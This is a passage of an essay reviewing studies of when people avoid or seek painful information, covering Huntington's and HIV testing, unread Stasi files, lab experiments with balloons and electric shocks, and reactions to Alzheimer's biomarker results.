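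When they joined, 60% of these participants said that a preference for living with uncertainty was an important reason they hadn't taken the test, while 20% said this of the financial cost and 8% of the time it takes. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington’s Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019) describes a later analysis of 733 of them, in which the two main reasons were that there is no effective treatment and that the knowledge can't be undone. Practical obstacles seem to have mattered much less to this group than the prospect of living with bad news.

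People who take the test accept roughly even odds of terrible news. Baig and colleagues had data on why 4,743 of them did so, and each person could give more than one reason. About 71% wanted to reduce uncertainty, 58% to plan for the future, 38% to inform relatives and 23% to make decisions about having children. Curiosity was among the rarer reasons. Planning and informing relatives are practical uses of the result. "Reducing uncertainty" could mean wanting to understand one's own future, but it could equally mean wanting the worry to stop, as it did for Tom, the imaginary patient who took a useless test because not knowing felt so bad. Few of these people gave a reason that clearly meant wanting the truth for its own sake.

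### Planning for a life without the disease

Oster and colleagues studied how people who remain untested live with the risk. At each visit, participants estimated their own chance of carrying the gene, and a clinician examined them for signs of the disease without telling them the outcome. Those with few signs put their chance at about 40% on average, a little below the true figure. As the signs became more definite, the true chance rose towards 100%, but participants' estimates rose only to just over 50%. Among those whose signs the clinicians considered unmistakable, 11% said there was no chance that they had the gene.

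Huntington's disease can impair thinking, so some participants may have been confused. But people with fairly mild signs also didn't revise their estimates much, and confusion alone would not explain why the errors were mostly optimistic.

The participants also reported events in their lives, such as marriages and new jobs. Those who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire in a given period as those who knew they didn't. They were also more likely to make major financial changes, divorce, change their recreation or become pregnant, although the pregnancy result depends on very few people. People who didn't know whether they carried the gene behaved almost exactly like those who knew they didn't, even though somebody with a 50% chance of having it would be expected to fall somewhere in between. This was largely true even of people whose symptoms put their chance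 above 90%, though they may have been somewhat more likely to retire.

To explain this, Oster and colleagues adapt Brunnermeier and Parker's theory of chosen optimism. Suppose an untested woman believes she is healthy and plans accordingly. Let p be her true chance of having the gene, δ the value she gets from looking forward to a healthy life, and Ω the eventual loss from having made the wrong plans if she turns out to be ill. If C is the cost of the test in money and trouble, taking it is worth

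p(Ω − δ) − C

to her. With probability p, the test brings bad news. It then saves her Ω by letting her plan properly, but it takes away δ, because she can no longer believe she is healthy. (If p is high enough, she will start planning for illness even without a test, and the formula changes.)

Suppose Ω is 0.6, δ is 0.5 and C is 0.06, on a scale where a healthy life with the right plans is worth 1. At even odds, the test is worth 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.06 = −0.01, so she declines it. If feelings about the future didn't matter, δ would be zero and the same test would be worth 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.06 = 0.24. Hope therefore makes her sensitive to a small inconvenience that she would otherwise ignore. This makes people's stated reasons harder to interpret, since someone can honestly blame the paperwork even though it would not have stopped them if they had nothing to fear.

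If symptoms raise her chance to 80%, the test is worth 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.02, and she takes it. As predicted, people were more likely to take the test when their symptoms were worse, particularly after new ones appeared. In a separate dataset, 75% of untested people who noticed symptoms later took a test to confirm the disease, perhaps because they had little hope left to lose.

Ruth, the imaginary patient who declined a useless test, would also mind a test less as her symptoms made her more certain she was ill, but she would mind it less if she became more certain she was healthy, too. If people at risk were like her, testing might have become more common as they passed middle age without symptoms, but it didn't. This is some evidence for chosen optimism, though a test is also less useful to someone who is probably healthy.

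Oster and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison of life plans. People who take the test may differ from those who don't, and someone already thinking about early retirement might get tested partly to help them decide. Even so, the over-optimistic beliefs, together with the plans that match them, are some of the best evidence that people hold comforting illusions about things that are very important to them, and that doing so has some practical downsides.

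Oster and colleagues stress that in their model these people are not making a mistake, because they gain more from hope than they lose from bad plans. But in that model, as in Brunnermeier and Parker's, knowledge matters only for how it affects people's plans and feelings.

### Paying people to collect HIV results

Many people take an HIV test and never find out the result. Hertwig and Ellerbrock (2022), in *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation*, cite a study in which as many as 55% did not return for it. They may have lost their nerve after taking the test, or the time and money needed for a second trip to the clinic may have deterred them.

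In an experiment in rural Malawi, published in 2008, the economist Rebecca Thornton tested how much small payments affect whether people learn their HIV test results. People took the test and were randomly offered a payment, or none, for collecting the result at a nearby centre. Of those offered nothing, 34% collected their results, and even the smallest payment roughly doubled that share.

The payments were assigned at random, so people who could earn money were no braver on average than people who couldn't. The difference in attendance between the two groups shows that many of those who stayed away without a payment had no deep objection to knowing. Some may have found the journey inconvenient, and some may have dreaded the result only slightly. A survey of clinic records would have counted them all as avoiding information.

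The money may also have reduced the stigma of visiting. If people go to the centre only to hear about HIV, a visit may suggest to the neighbours that the visitor is worried. A payment gives everybody another reason to go. This would fit Offer and colleagues' finding that perceived stigma is the best predictor of avoidance, and it means that a payment can raise attendance without compensating anyone for the pain of bad news.

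Oster and colleagues report that about 20% of people did not collect their HIV test results even though they would have been paid to do so. Because they gave up money, this is better evidence of avoidance than an uncollected result at an ordinary clinic. It is still not conclusive, because a small payment might not make up for a long walk or a lost day's work. If dread was the reason, it outweighed both the payment and the benefits of knowing, since people who know they have HIV can seek treatment and protect their partners.

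After learning their HIV status, people behaved much like those at risk of Huntington's. In Malawi, and in American studies that Oster and colleagues cite, people who learned they had HIV took fewer sexual risks, while those who learned they didn't have it carried on as before. Those without HIV may have been living as if they were healthy all along.

### The unread secret police files

The best-known records outside medicine are those of the Stasi, the East German secret police. By 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees and some 200,000 unofficial informants, many of whom reported on colleagues, friends or relatives. Under a law passed in December 1991, people can apply to read the files the Stasi kept on them.

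Hertwig and Ellerbrock report a representative survey of 2,317 people who had lived in East Germany and were at least 25 when the Berlin Wall fell. About 42% thought the Stasi might have kept a file on them, but only 28% of that group had applied to see it. People could learn from the files who had betrayed them or why they had never got into university.

Hertwig and Ellerbrock surveyed 134 people who believed they had a file and had chosen not to read it. The most common reason, given by 78%, was that the information was no longer relevant to their lives. Respondents also feared finding an informant among their colleagues (58%) or their friends and family (55%), and worried that they would find it harder to trust people (44%). About 40% mentioned the bureaucracy, 39% thought they already knew what was in the file, and 29% doubted that it was accurate.

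Of the 105 people who called the information irrelevant, only one gave no other reason, and about 70% also feared that somebody close to them had been an informant. This suggests that most of them were avoiding the information, not merely indifferent to it. In separate interviews with 22 people, one man used the words "relevance" or "relevant" 21 times. He meant that the file couldn't change the past, not that it didn't interest him, and he also said that knowing who had informed on him could "haunt you for a lifetime".

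People may also blame bureaucracy when something else is stopping them. Another man had filled in the application more than once without sending it. He complained about the procedure, then said almost at once that he did not want to be disappointed by reading who had betrayed him. He suspected a former partner. The current application process is arguably simpler than applying for a passport, so bureaucracy probably wasn't his real obstacle, though a questionnaire might have recorded it as one.

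Some people declined to read their Stasi files for reasons unrelated to painful truths. About 38% of those who declined objected to judging East Germany solely by the Stasi. One loyal former citizen refused to "beg" the reunified state for a file he considered his own, which makes his decision a political protest.

None of the people interviewed seemed to consider that a file might clear the person they suspected. Hertwig and Ellerbrock think this fits the regret theory, in which people make choices to avoid the worst regret they can imagine, but one would expect the same of anyone already fairly sure the news is bad. The participants had responded to newspaper and radio appeals for people who did not want to read their files, so they had presumably thought about the matter. People who had never got round to applying were less likely to volunteer, and nobody knows how many of the unread files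 belong to them.

By the end of 2020, people had made almost 2.2 million applications to see Stasi files. One applicant was Roland Jahn, who later ran the archive. He discovered that a tutor's report had led to his expulsion from university, and that his lawyer, whom he considered a friend, was an informant. Knowing this, he said, "helped me to retrieve the life that had been stolen from me". According to the archive's reports, many applicants want to come to terms with their personal history.

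Jahn's account looks more like evidence of a desire for understanding than anything in the Huntington's records does. He could do little about the expulsion by then, and the news about his lawyer must have hurt. But he was describing the effect of the knowledge after he had it, and that effect was evidently good. He may have applied because he expected to feel better, or because he hoped to hold somebody responsible. An application would be a clear choice of a painful and useless truth only if the applicant expected neither relief nor a chance to hold anyone responsible.

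### Investors in falling markets

Investors are less likely to log on to their portfolios on days when the market is down, according to Scientific American's *Why Do People Avoid Facts That Could Help Them?*. The stakes are much lower than with a fatal disease, but this behavior is easier to interpret than medical records because the usual practical obstacles can't explain why the same people look more often on some days than on others. Logging on takes the same few seconds whether the market is up or down, it carries no stigma because nobody else need know about it, and investors have no reason to trust their account statements less when prices fall.

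The obvious explanation for why investors check their accounts more on good days than on bad days is how they expect the information to feel. An investor who hears on the radio that shares have fallen already knows roughly what has happened to their savings, and checking the account would only add the exact amount. But the difference between good and bad days doesn't show whether investors dread seeing losses or enjoy seeing gains. Someone who normally checks once a week, but checks every day when prices are rising, is seeking out good news and may not be avoiding bad news at all. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare both kinds of day with days when the market hardly moves.

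Checking an account may also be more useful on some days than on others. Some investors may log on after a rise because they want to sell at a profit, and not after a fall because they plan to hold their shares until the price recovers. An investor who does look on a bad day has not necessarily chosen truth over comfort, since they may need to decide whether to sell.

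## Laboratory experiments on useless and unpleasant information

Investors and readers of Stasi files may have practical uses for what they learn, but an experimenter can remove such uses in a laboratory. For example, if a computer has already drawn a lottery result and participants will get any winnings whether or not they look, looking can't earn them anything. The experimenter can also charge people for looking, or for not looking, which helps separate those who want to stay ignorant from those who don't care. The main drawback is that the bad news is usually mild, because it would be unethical to expose participants to something as painful as the discovery of an affair.

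### How people weigh use, feeling and understanding

Kelly and Sharot asked people how useful information would be, rather than making it useless. They ran five studies with 543 participants: three about personal traits, one about finance and one about health. In the finance study, participants imagined a crystal ball that could tell them, for example, their income percentile. In the health study, they imagined that the researchers knew whether each participant had genes that made various conditions more likely, from Alzheimer's disease to a strong immune system.

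Participants rated how much they wanted to know each of 40 facts, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely). They then rated each fact for usefulness, feeling and frequency of thought. Kelly and Sharot used regression to find the weights on these three ratings that best predicted how much people wanted to know a fact. The weights correspond to a, b and c in the formula V = aI + bH + cC. Each weight is the predicted increase in the wish to know when a fact scores one point higher on that measure and the same on the other two.

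| | Usefulness (a) | Feeling (b) | Frequency of thought (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Personal traits** (first study) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| **Finance** (first session) | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| **Health** | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Suppose two traits are equally useful to hear about, but hearing about one would hurt two points more, and the person thinks about it three points more often. The extra pain lowers the wish to know by 2 × 0.12 = 0.24, and the more frequent thinking raises it by 3 × 0.09 = 0.27, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

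These are averages, and people differed a lot. Kelly and Sharot called a motive dominant for a person if its weight was at least 1.25 times that of each other motive. For personal traits, feeling was dominant for 28% of people, frequency of thought for 26% and usefulness for 20%. For health, usefulness was dominant for 58%, feeling for 20% and frequency of thought for 11%.

Kelly and Sharot tested some people again about three weeks later, with different questions, to see whether the weights were stable. On a scale where 1 would mean perfect agreement, the two sets of weights for personal traits agreed at 0.30 for usefulness, 0.54 for feeling and 0.56 for frequency of thought. For finance, the figures were 0.32, 0.33 and 0.02. So a person who wants to know about the traits they often think about will probably still want to three weeks later, but this pattern doesn't hold for financial topics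 such as exchange rates. The weights for usefulness and feeling were also fairly consistent between the finance and health studies, though only 38 people took both.

In two samples, people who gave more weight to frequency of thought reported fewer symptoms of poor mental health (a correlation of about −0.24). This is slight evidence against the suspicion that people who think often about a trait are just worrying about it, since worriers would more likely report more symptoms.

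A more serious limitation is that participants never received any of the information. They also said what they wanted to know before they rated how useful it would be and how it would feel, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choices.

### Looking up what one missed

A balloon game comes much closer to offering information that is both painful and useless. In *The Lure of Counterfactual Curiosity*, FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama (2021) had participants choose how many times, from 1 to 12, to pump up a balloon on a screen. Each pump earned points, but every balloon had a random safe limit, and participants who went past it got nothing. After each round, they could find out what the limit had been.

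Learning the balloon's limit was nearly always bad news for a player who had stopped in time. Somebody who safely pumped five times knew the limit was between 5 and 12, so they had a one-in-eight chance of learning that they had stopped at exactly the right point. Otherwise they would learn that they could have won more. The information was also practically useless, since the next balloon's limit would be random too.

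FitzGibbon and colleagues ran five versions with 30 people each, and varied what it cost to look.

| Cost of seeing the limit | Share of safe rounds in which players looked |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% |
| Four seconds of rapid key-pressing, with no money at stake | 56% |
| Four seconds of rapid key-pressing, with money at stake | 46% |
| A five-second wait | 44% |
| Five points | 18% |

On average, players felt worse after looking than after not looking, and the more they had missed out on, the worse they felt. The worse they felt, the more they pumped the next balloon, which made them more likely to burst it.

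Players might have looked because they wrongly thought it would help them in later rounds. FitzGibbon and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which players had ten practice rounds and then only one balloon that counted, with each pump worth 20 pence. Of the 216 people who won money on it, 153 (71%) chose to wait 30 seconds to see how much more they could have won. Their mood fell by 113 points on a 400-point scale, compared with 21 points for those who didn't look.

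This is some of the best evidence that people will seek out information that is both useless and likely to hurt, but it does not show that they want it very much. Points per pump varied at random from 1 to 100, so a typical safe round of five pumps earned about 250 points. Players had to give up five points for the information, about 2% of a typical win, yet they declined more than four times out of five.

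People may also look out of a habit that is useful outside the laboratory. *Counterfactual curiosity* (Fitzgibbon and Murayama, 2022) lists long-term usefulness among several reasons why people look up what might have been. Someone who always checks whether the other supermarket queue moved faster will sometimes learn which queue to join next time. They may keep checking out of habit when there is nothing to learn, even if they don't value the truth for itself.

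### Electric pens and pictures of violence

The balloon game gave people unpleasant news, but in other experiments the unpleasant part is getting the answer. The best-known example is from *The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016), in which 54 students waited beside some pens left over from another study, thinking the real experiment had yet to start. Some of the pens gave an electric shock when clicked. Half the students had pens with coloured stickers showing which ones would shock them, and the other half had ten identical-looking pens.

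According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, students who couldn't tell which pens would give an electric shock clicked about five pens, while those who could tell clicked about one safe pen and two that gave shocks. Hsee and Ruan conclude that people have an inherent desire to resolve uncertainty and will act on it even if they expect to suffer.

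However, the difference in shocks was small. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* reports that half the pens were live, so five clicks would give two or three shocks on average. The students who knew what would happen still gave themselves about two. Boredom, or curiosity about what a shock feels like, may therefore explain most of the shocks. Another experiment, *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, supports this. Its participants could give themselves four types of shock, including one of unpredictable strength. They showed no clear preference for the unpredictable type, and most tried all four.

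Hsee and Ruan found similar results with sounds. Students could click 48 buttons, each of which played either running water or nails on a chalkboard. They clicked about 39 when most buttons were unlabelled and about 28 when most were labelled, and those who clicked more felt worse afterwards.

People will also accept pain for an answer when they have something else to do. In *When knowledge hurts* (Bode, Sun and colleagues, 2023), 40 people watched coin flips that would win them one of two sums. They kept the winnings either way, but had to accept painful heat on the forearm to learn which sum they had won. Even at the highest pain level, they accepted the heat in nearly half the trials. This shows that people can want useless information quite strongly, but not that they want *painful* information, since every outcome was a win.

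*Choosing the negative* (Oosterwijk, 2017) tested whether people choose unpleasant content when they know roughly what they will get. In two studies, 100 Amsterdam students saw pairs of small pictures for two seconds and chose one to view at full size. In a third, 73 students chose between written descriptions, such as "chopped-off hand and wrist" and "a spread-out hand".

Students chose pictures of people involved in death or violence over neutral pictures 58% to 67% of the time, but over pleasant pictures only 43% to 47% of the time. They chose close-ups of injuries over neutral pictures only 35% to 43% of the time. Students who chose more of the violent scenes rated them as more interesting but not more intense, which suggests that they weren't just looking for thrills.

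Oosterwijk proposes that such scenes raise questions viewers want answered, such as what happened and how the people know each other. Some may also feel a duty to know about other people's suffering. But the students had to look at one picture or the other, and a picture of people at a bus stop may have seemed dull. The pictures also contained no information about the students' own lives, so no student had to give up a comforting belief.

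### Preferring news of gains

People generally prefer good news about their own money. Caroline Charpentier, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Tali Sharot found that people would pay for useless knowledge when they expected it to be good and pay for ignorance when they expected it to be bad. In ScienceDaily's *How your brain decides between knowledge and ignorance* (2019), the lead author explains that believing something will happen can affect people in much the same way as the event itself, which is the central idea of the anticipatory-utility models.

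In the lottery experiments of *Curiosity or savouring*, people were more curious about gains than losses, but greater uncertainty about the outcome made them more curious about both. In two of the three experiments, uncertainty raised curiosity about gains and losses by roughly the same amount. So people seem to want to settle open questions as well as to hear good news, and these desires conflict when the news is likely to be bad.

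In *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking*, participants who took a placebo would pay more for information as possible gains grew, but not as possible losses grew. Those who took L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine levels, would pay more as either grew. The drug seems more likely to have strengthened an urge to find out than to have changed anyone's considered view of the value of truth.

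In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2016) tested how the size of a possible prize affects people's desire to know whether they have won it. The 194 participants, mostly students, had sealed envelopes that might contain money, and could pay 50 cents to open an envelope early or to delay opening it. When the envelope might hold $100, 43% paid to open it early and 25% paid to delay. When it might hold $10, 18% paid to open it early and 36% paid to delay.

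Ganguly and Tasoff take this as evidence that people want information more when it concerns a more attractive future. But more money is also at stake with a $100 prize than with a $10 prize, so ordinary curiosity about important questions would produce the same result.

### Paying to avoid a herpes test

The same participants also made choices about real tests for the two types of herpes simplex virus. Of the two, 93% of them considered type 2 worse. According to Claremont Graduate University's *CGU study finds that college students will pay to avoid STD testing*, the researchers drew participants' blood before offering them the tests, so people who declined were not just trying to avoid a needle.

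| | Gave up $10 to avoid the test | Gave up $10 to have the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Type 1** | 6.7% | 22.7% |
| **Type 2** | 11.9% | 25.3% |

The abstract of *Fantasy and Dread* says that people were three times as likely to avoid the type 2 test as the type 1 test, but that figure seems to come from the half of the sample who did this part of the experiment first. In the full sample, avoiding the type 2 test was less than twice as common. Participants put their chance of having type 2 at only 10% on average, compared with 34% for type 1, so they more often avoided the test they thought was less likely to be positive. This fits the idea that they were responding to how bad the news would be rather than how likely it was.

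Greater fear of a disease did not always make people more likely to avoid testing. In a third experiment, Ganguly and Tasoff asked people when they would want to be tested for two fictional diseases. People feared one much more than the other, with average ratings of 6.1 and 4.4 out of 7, but about 15% would never take the test for the worse disease and about 16% would never take it for the milder one. Some people did put off the test longer for the worse disease.

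Ganguly and Tasoff also asked participants in the herpes study directly whether they would like to know if they had the virus, and 83% said yes. So did 60% of the 25 or so people who had just given up $10 to avoid at least one of the tests. About five of them had paid to have the other test, which explains some of the yes answers. Of the avoiders who said no, 90% gave unnecessary stress or anxiety as a reason.

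These refusals are strong evidence of avoidance because the participants gave up money. Paying to have a test is much weaker evidence of a desire for truth, because the result was useful. Of those who said they would like to know, 76% wanted to avoid infecting others.

The information was also useful in the screams experiment by Sonderegger and colleagues, where participants were more likely, on average, to avoid finding out if they thought others would. To see who was behind this average, Sonderegger and colleagues asked each participant what they would do for every possible number of avoiders in their group:

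- About 42% would always find out.
- Just under 9% would always avoid finding out.
- About 20% became more likely to avoid finding out as more of the others did.
- About 20% became *less* likely to avoid finding out as more of the others did.

The mixture matters because a few determined avoiders can change how a whole group behaves. In simulated groups where everyone else copied avoidance, a median of 22% of members avoided the information when 10% were determined avoiders, and a median of 100% did when 20% were. Real groups should be less easily swayed, since many members would find out regardless of what others did, and some would do the opposite of the group.

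### Why people look in some experiments and not in others

Twice as many people paid for the type 2 herpes test as paid to avoid it, and most players in the balloon game wouldn't spend five points to see what they had missed. People seem to seek out trivial bad news and avoid serious bad news, but these results are exceptions to that pattern.

How long the news will matter probably explains part of the difference. A balloon player who missed 60 pence will have forgotten it by the evening, but herpes is a lifelong infection. Attention may explain more. By the end of a round, a player is already thinking about the balloon, so seeing the limit settles a question without bringing up a new subject. Many students rarely think about herpes, and a positive test would make them think about it often. According to information-gap theory, this makes people more likely to look at the balloon's limit and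 to avoid the test result.

FitzGibbon and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell how many of the people who don't look are avoiding the information and how many are indifferent to it. They describe a method that could distinguish the two. Participants have a 50% chance of receiving a piece of news, and can pay to raise or lower that chance. Someone who pays to lower it wants to avoid the news, and someone who pays nothing probably doesn't care much either way.

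### Truth, urge or relief

People may look at useless bad news for at least three reasons. They may value the truth, feel an urge to look that they would not endorse on reflection, or find not knowing more unpleasant than the news.

The best evidence for an urge comes from an online experiment by Hsee and Ruan, who showed people obscured pictures of bugs such as cockroaches and centipedes. People who had to predict how they would feel before deciding whether to reveal the pictures clicked on fewer of them and felt happier. If they had already weighed their disgust against their wish to know, making the prediction should have made little difference. The result is also hard to reconcile with Hsee and Ruan's claim that people act on curiosity even when they expect to suffer, because many participants seem not to have thought about the suffering until somebody asked.

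Feeling worse after looking is weaker evidence of an urge to look. The balloon players probably regretted stopping too soon, but they may still have been glad they looked.

Some evidence also supports the idea that people seek information to relieve the discomfort of not knowing. *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* reports lottery experiments whose main result is in the title. Bode and colleagues found that more anxious people were more willing to accept mild pain to learn the result of a coin flip, with correlations of about 0.35, although they tested many such correlations. In *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information*, Vainapel, Shani and Shalvi (2021) give the same explanation for why people check the winning numbers for a lottery ticket they forgot to submit.

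The balloon experiments can't rule out that people looked to relieve the discomfort of not knowing. Players who looked at the limit felt worse than players who didn't, but the players chose whether to look, and those who did may have been the ones who would have been most bothered by not knowing. A better experiment would ask everyone whether they wanted to see the limit, then show it to a random half of those who said yes. If those who saw it felt better than those who didn't, looking brought relief. If they felt worse, relief could explain their wish to look only if they had wrongly expected looking to make them feel better.

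To test for an urge, the experimenter could let participants decide before the game whether the option to look should appear. People who regard their curiosity as a weakness should prefer to remove the option, just as some dieters keep biscuits out of the house. The next day, the experimenter could also ask those who looked whether they were glad they did.

Someone who felt worse for looking but was glad to have looked might only have wanted the question settled. To test whether people care about the answer being true, an experiment could have participants choose whether another player sees the real limit or a false message saying they had stopped at exactly the right point. Either message would settle the question, and the player would never learn if it was false. Arrieta Zefferino and Bolte's experiment used choices for other people in a similar way. The amounts at stake would have to be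 large enough for the false message to feel clearly better. Otherwise, choosing the truth would mean giving up almost nothing. Weijers and Nicholls made this objection to Rowland's two equally happy lives.

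## Whether uncertainty is more distressing than definite bad news

A person can want to know whether they are ill even if a diagnosis would feel worse than not knowing. Tom, the imaginary patient who took a useless test, felt −71 while he didn't know whether he was ill, and would have felt −100 after a definite diagnosis. He took the test because good and bad news averaged −50, which was better than not knowing. People often say that waiting for bad news is worse than getting it, but taken literally, that wasn't true of Tom.

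If p is the chance of bad news and u(p) is how a person feels when they believe in that chance, Tom takes the test because

u(p) < p × u(1) + (1 − p) × u(0)

Someone for whom the waiting really is the worst part meets a much stricter condition:

u(p) < u(1)

That person would feel better after the test whatever the result, while Tom would feel better only if the result was good. There is fairly good evidence that people can be like Tom. The evidence that they find uncertainty worse than bad news is weaker, and some of it is equally consistent with people being like Tom.

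### Guessing where the snake is

*Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 45 people went through 320 trials. In each trial, they saw one of two rocks on a screen and guessed whether a snake was under it. If there was a snake, they got a painful electric shock to the left hand, whatever they had guessed. A correct guess earned five pence. The odds changed without warning every 26 to 38 trials. The chance of a snake was either 90% for one rock and 10% for the other, 70% and 30%, or 50% for both. Every few trials, participants rated how stressed they felt.

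The researchers measured uncertainty as p(1 − p), the variance of an event that either happens or doesn't, where p is the chance of a shock. It is zero when a shock is certain or impossible and highest, at 0.25, when the chance is 50%. For p they used each participant's apparent belief about the chance of a shock, which they inferred from the participant's guesses with a model of how people learn. A participant who hadn't noticed that a safe rock had become dangerous therefore counted as confident.

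Participants were most stressed when they believed the chance of a shock was 50%. Their pupils also widened and their skin conducted electricity better, both signs of arousal. The believed odds predicted stress better than the true odds did. Participants whose stress followed their uncertainty more closely tended to guess better (a correlation of 0.37), so this kind of stress may help people learn about a threat.

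Nobody in the experiment was ever sure of a shock, and the formula scores a 90% chance the same as a 10% chance, so the results don't show that people would rather be sure of a shock than face an even chance of one. Whenever one rock was very dangerous, the other was very safe, so the predictable stretches included both clear warnings and clear reassurance. Lower stress in those stretches suggests that this mixture is easier to bear than constant doubt. Tom would agree, although he dreads a definite diagnosis most of all.

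Some of the stress may also have come from having to guess. When the odds were even, participants could do no better than chance, and they took longest to decide. A person who hates losing five pence through bad luck would be more stressed on those trials even if the shocks didn't bother them.

### Being sure of a shock

Two later experiments included a shock that was certain to come. In Huang, Shang and colleagues (2017), *Dread of uncertain pain*, one symbol always came before a shock, another never did, and a question mark meant a 50% chance of one. The researchers analysed data from 17 men, who rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how anxious they had been while waiting.

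| What the symbol meant | Average anxiety |
|---|---|
| **No shock** | 15.1 |
| **A certain shock** | 60.8 |
| **An even chance, and no shock came** | 64.0 |
| **An even chance, and a shock came** | 65.0 |

Here uncertainty raised anxiety only about four points more than definite bad news did. Expecting a shock at all raised it by about 46 points.

The same ratings give much stronger support to the weaker claim that finding out helps on average. A man who saw a question mark had an anxiety rating of about 64.5. If he had learned immediately whether a shock was coming, his rating would have been 60.8 half the time and 15.1 the other half, or about 38 on average. Knowing would have lowered his rating by about 26 points on average, with nearly all of the reduction coming from the times when no shock was coming.

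*Time Course of Neural Process of Certain and Uncertain Punishment* (Qiu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied shocks given as punishment. Each of 21 students received money from an "investor" (a computer program), decided how much to give back, and then saw whether the investor would definitely shock them, might shock them or would not shock them. The students reported the most anxiety when a shock was only possible. Although all the shocks were equally strong, a brain response that the researchers use as a measure of felt pain was larger when the shock had been uncertain than when it had been certain.

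Their other brain measures were less clear. An early response that is usually larger for bad outcomes was larger for the certain shock at some electrodes, and a signal of anticipation just before the shock was about the same in both conditions. Both experiments were small, and they are not entirely independent replications because one researcher, Qingguo Ma, worked on both.

A shock is also an unusual kind of bad news. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, it came about a second after the symbol and lasted a thousandth of a second, and participants who knew it was coming could brace for it. A person who learns that they will develop Huntington's disease has decades to think about it, and the worst is still to come. De Berker and colleagues do not claim that long-lasting stress works like the brief stress they studied. On the other hand, people have time to get used to a diagnosis.

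### A year after a Huntington's result

Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues (1992), in *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease*, followed 135 people in a Canadian testing programme for a year. No direct test for the gene existed yet, so laboratories tracked nearby stretches of DNA through a family. This method could raise or lower a person's estimated risk, but it didn't always work. Thirty-seven people learned that their risk was higher than they had thought, 58 learned that it was lower, and 40 ended up with the same risk as before.

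A year later, the people with an increased risk and those with a decreased risk were both less depressed than the people whose risk hadn't changed, and both reported greater wellbeing. This is probably the most striking evidence that bad news can be less distressing than uncertainty.

However, people were not randomly assigned to the group whose risk was unchanged. Some had taken the test and got an uninformative result, and others had decided not to go through with it. Those who withdrew may have found the subject hardest to face, and families that couldn't supply enough DNA may have already had more deaths.

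Such differences can't be the whole explanation, because the wellbeing of the unchanged group fell below its own starting level. But the people in that group had asked to be tested and gone through counselling, so learning nothing left them disappointed as well as uncertain. We can infer little from their decline about the much larger number of people at risk who never ask for a test.

Comparing the people who got bad news with themselves before the test, when they were still uncertain about their risk, avoids this problem. Wiggins and colleagues found no significant change from the starting level at any of the three follow-ups, though distress and depression fell slightly over the year. On this comparison, knowing that their risk was high was about as hard to live with as uncertainty. That is still surprising for such a terrible disease, but people about to take a test are probably thinking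 about the disease more than usual, so their starting level may exaggerate how bad uncertainty normally feels.

Longer follow-ups show that some people suffer serious harm that the averages don't reflect. In 2003, Elisabeth Almqvist and colleagues reported on 202 people they had followed for five years after testing in Canada. Average distress fell after both good and bad news, but 14 of the 202 had a clinically significant adverse event, such as severe depression, in the first two years. By a broader definition, about 22% had an adverse event at some point, and these events were more common after bad news.

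In an earlier worldwide survey, Almqvist and colleagues found that 44 of 4,527 people tested had killed themselves, attempted suicide or entered a psychiatric hospital. All five who killed themselves already had signs of the disease. A Dutch team that followed people for seven to ten years found that those who dropped out had been more distressed before the test than those who stayed. Studies that can question only those who stay may therefore underestimate how hard bad news is to live with.

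Good news can also cause difficulties. In *Predictive testing for Huntington disease in Canada*, Huggins, Bloch and colleagues (1992) found that about 10% of 105 people who had learned that their risk was lower had unexpected difficulties. One reason may be that people have already made choices based on the expectation of illness. A man who assumed that he would be ill by 45 may have decided against children or long training, and must now live with decisions he needn't have made.

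### Waiting for an Alzheimer's result

Unlike the Huntington's studies, recent research on Alzheimer's disease includes a randomised comparison between people who know their results and people who are waiting for them. Amyloid, a protein linked to the disease, can build up in the brain for many years before any symptoms appear. A raised level makes dementia more likely but not certain.

For *No cognitive or psychological impact from returning research Alzheimer disease biomarkers*, Hartz, Jackson and colleagues (2026) recruited 341 people aged 65 or over who had no cognitive impairment and had already given samples or had scans for research. They offered these people their results, with an estimate of their risk of developing symptoms within five years. They then randomised 147 people to learn the results within several weeks or to wait a year, and 70 people in the early group and 66 in the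 late group received them.

Depression scores changed less favourably, by 0.7 points (confidence interval 0.0 to 1.3), in people who learned early that they had raised amyloid than in those who were still waiting. If waiting were worse than bad news, the people who learned early should have been less depressed. The researchers considered only a change of more than 4 points clinically significant, so the effect is very small, if there is one at all. Among people without raised amyloid, the difference was −0.1, so good news didn't noticeably help either.

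The simplest explanation is that the uncertainty wasn't bothering these people much. They felt well, they had volunteered for research on aging, and they had lived without the results until then. The researchers measured depression only at annual visits, so they would have missed distress that lasted a couple of weeks. The trial also can't show how bad news affects people who would refuse it. Goswami, Hartz and colleagues (2025) studied that group separately in *Research Participant Interest in Learning Results of Biomarker Tests for Alzheimer Disease*.

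Grill, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Amyloid Imaging and APOE Genotype Disclosure and Short-Term Psychological Distress*, studied 3,414 people who had no cognitive impairment and were hoping to join a trial of a drug that removes amyloid. At a single visit, each learned whether a scan had found no amyloid, an intermediate level or an elevated level, and how many copies they had of ApoE4, the gene variant that James Watson did not want to hear about. One to three days later, they answered questions about intrusive thoughts and avoidance, such as whether they had thought about the scan result when they didn't mean to. Scores could range from 0 to 75.

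| Scan result | Intrusive thoughts and avoidance | Change in concern about Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|
| **No amyloid detected** | 6.5 | −1.1 |
| **Intermediate** | 8.8 | +0.4 |
| **Elevated** | 10.5 | +0.8 |

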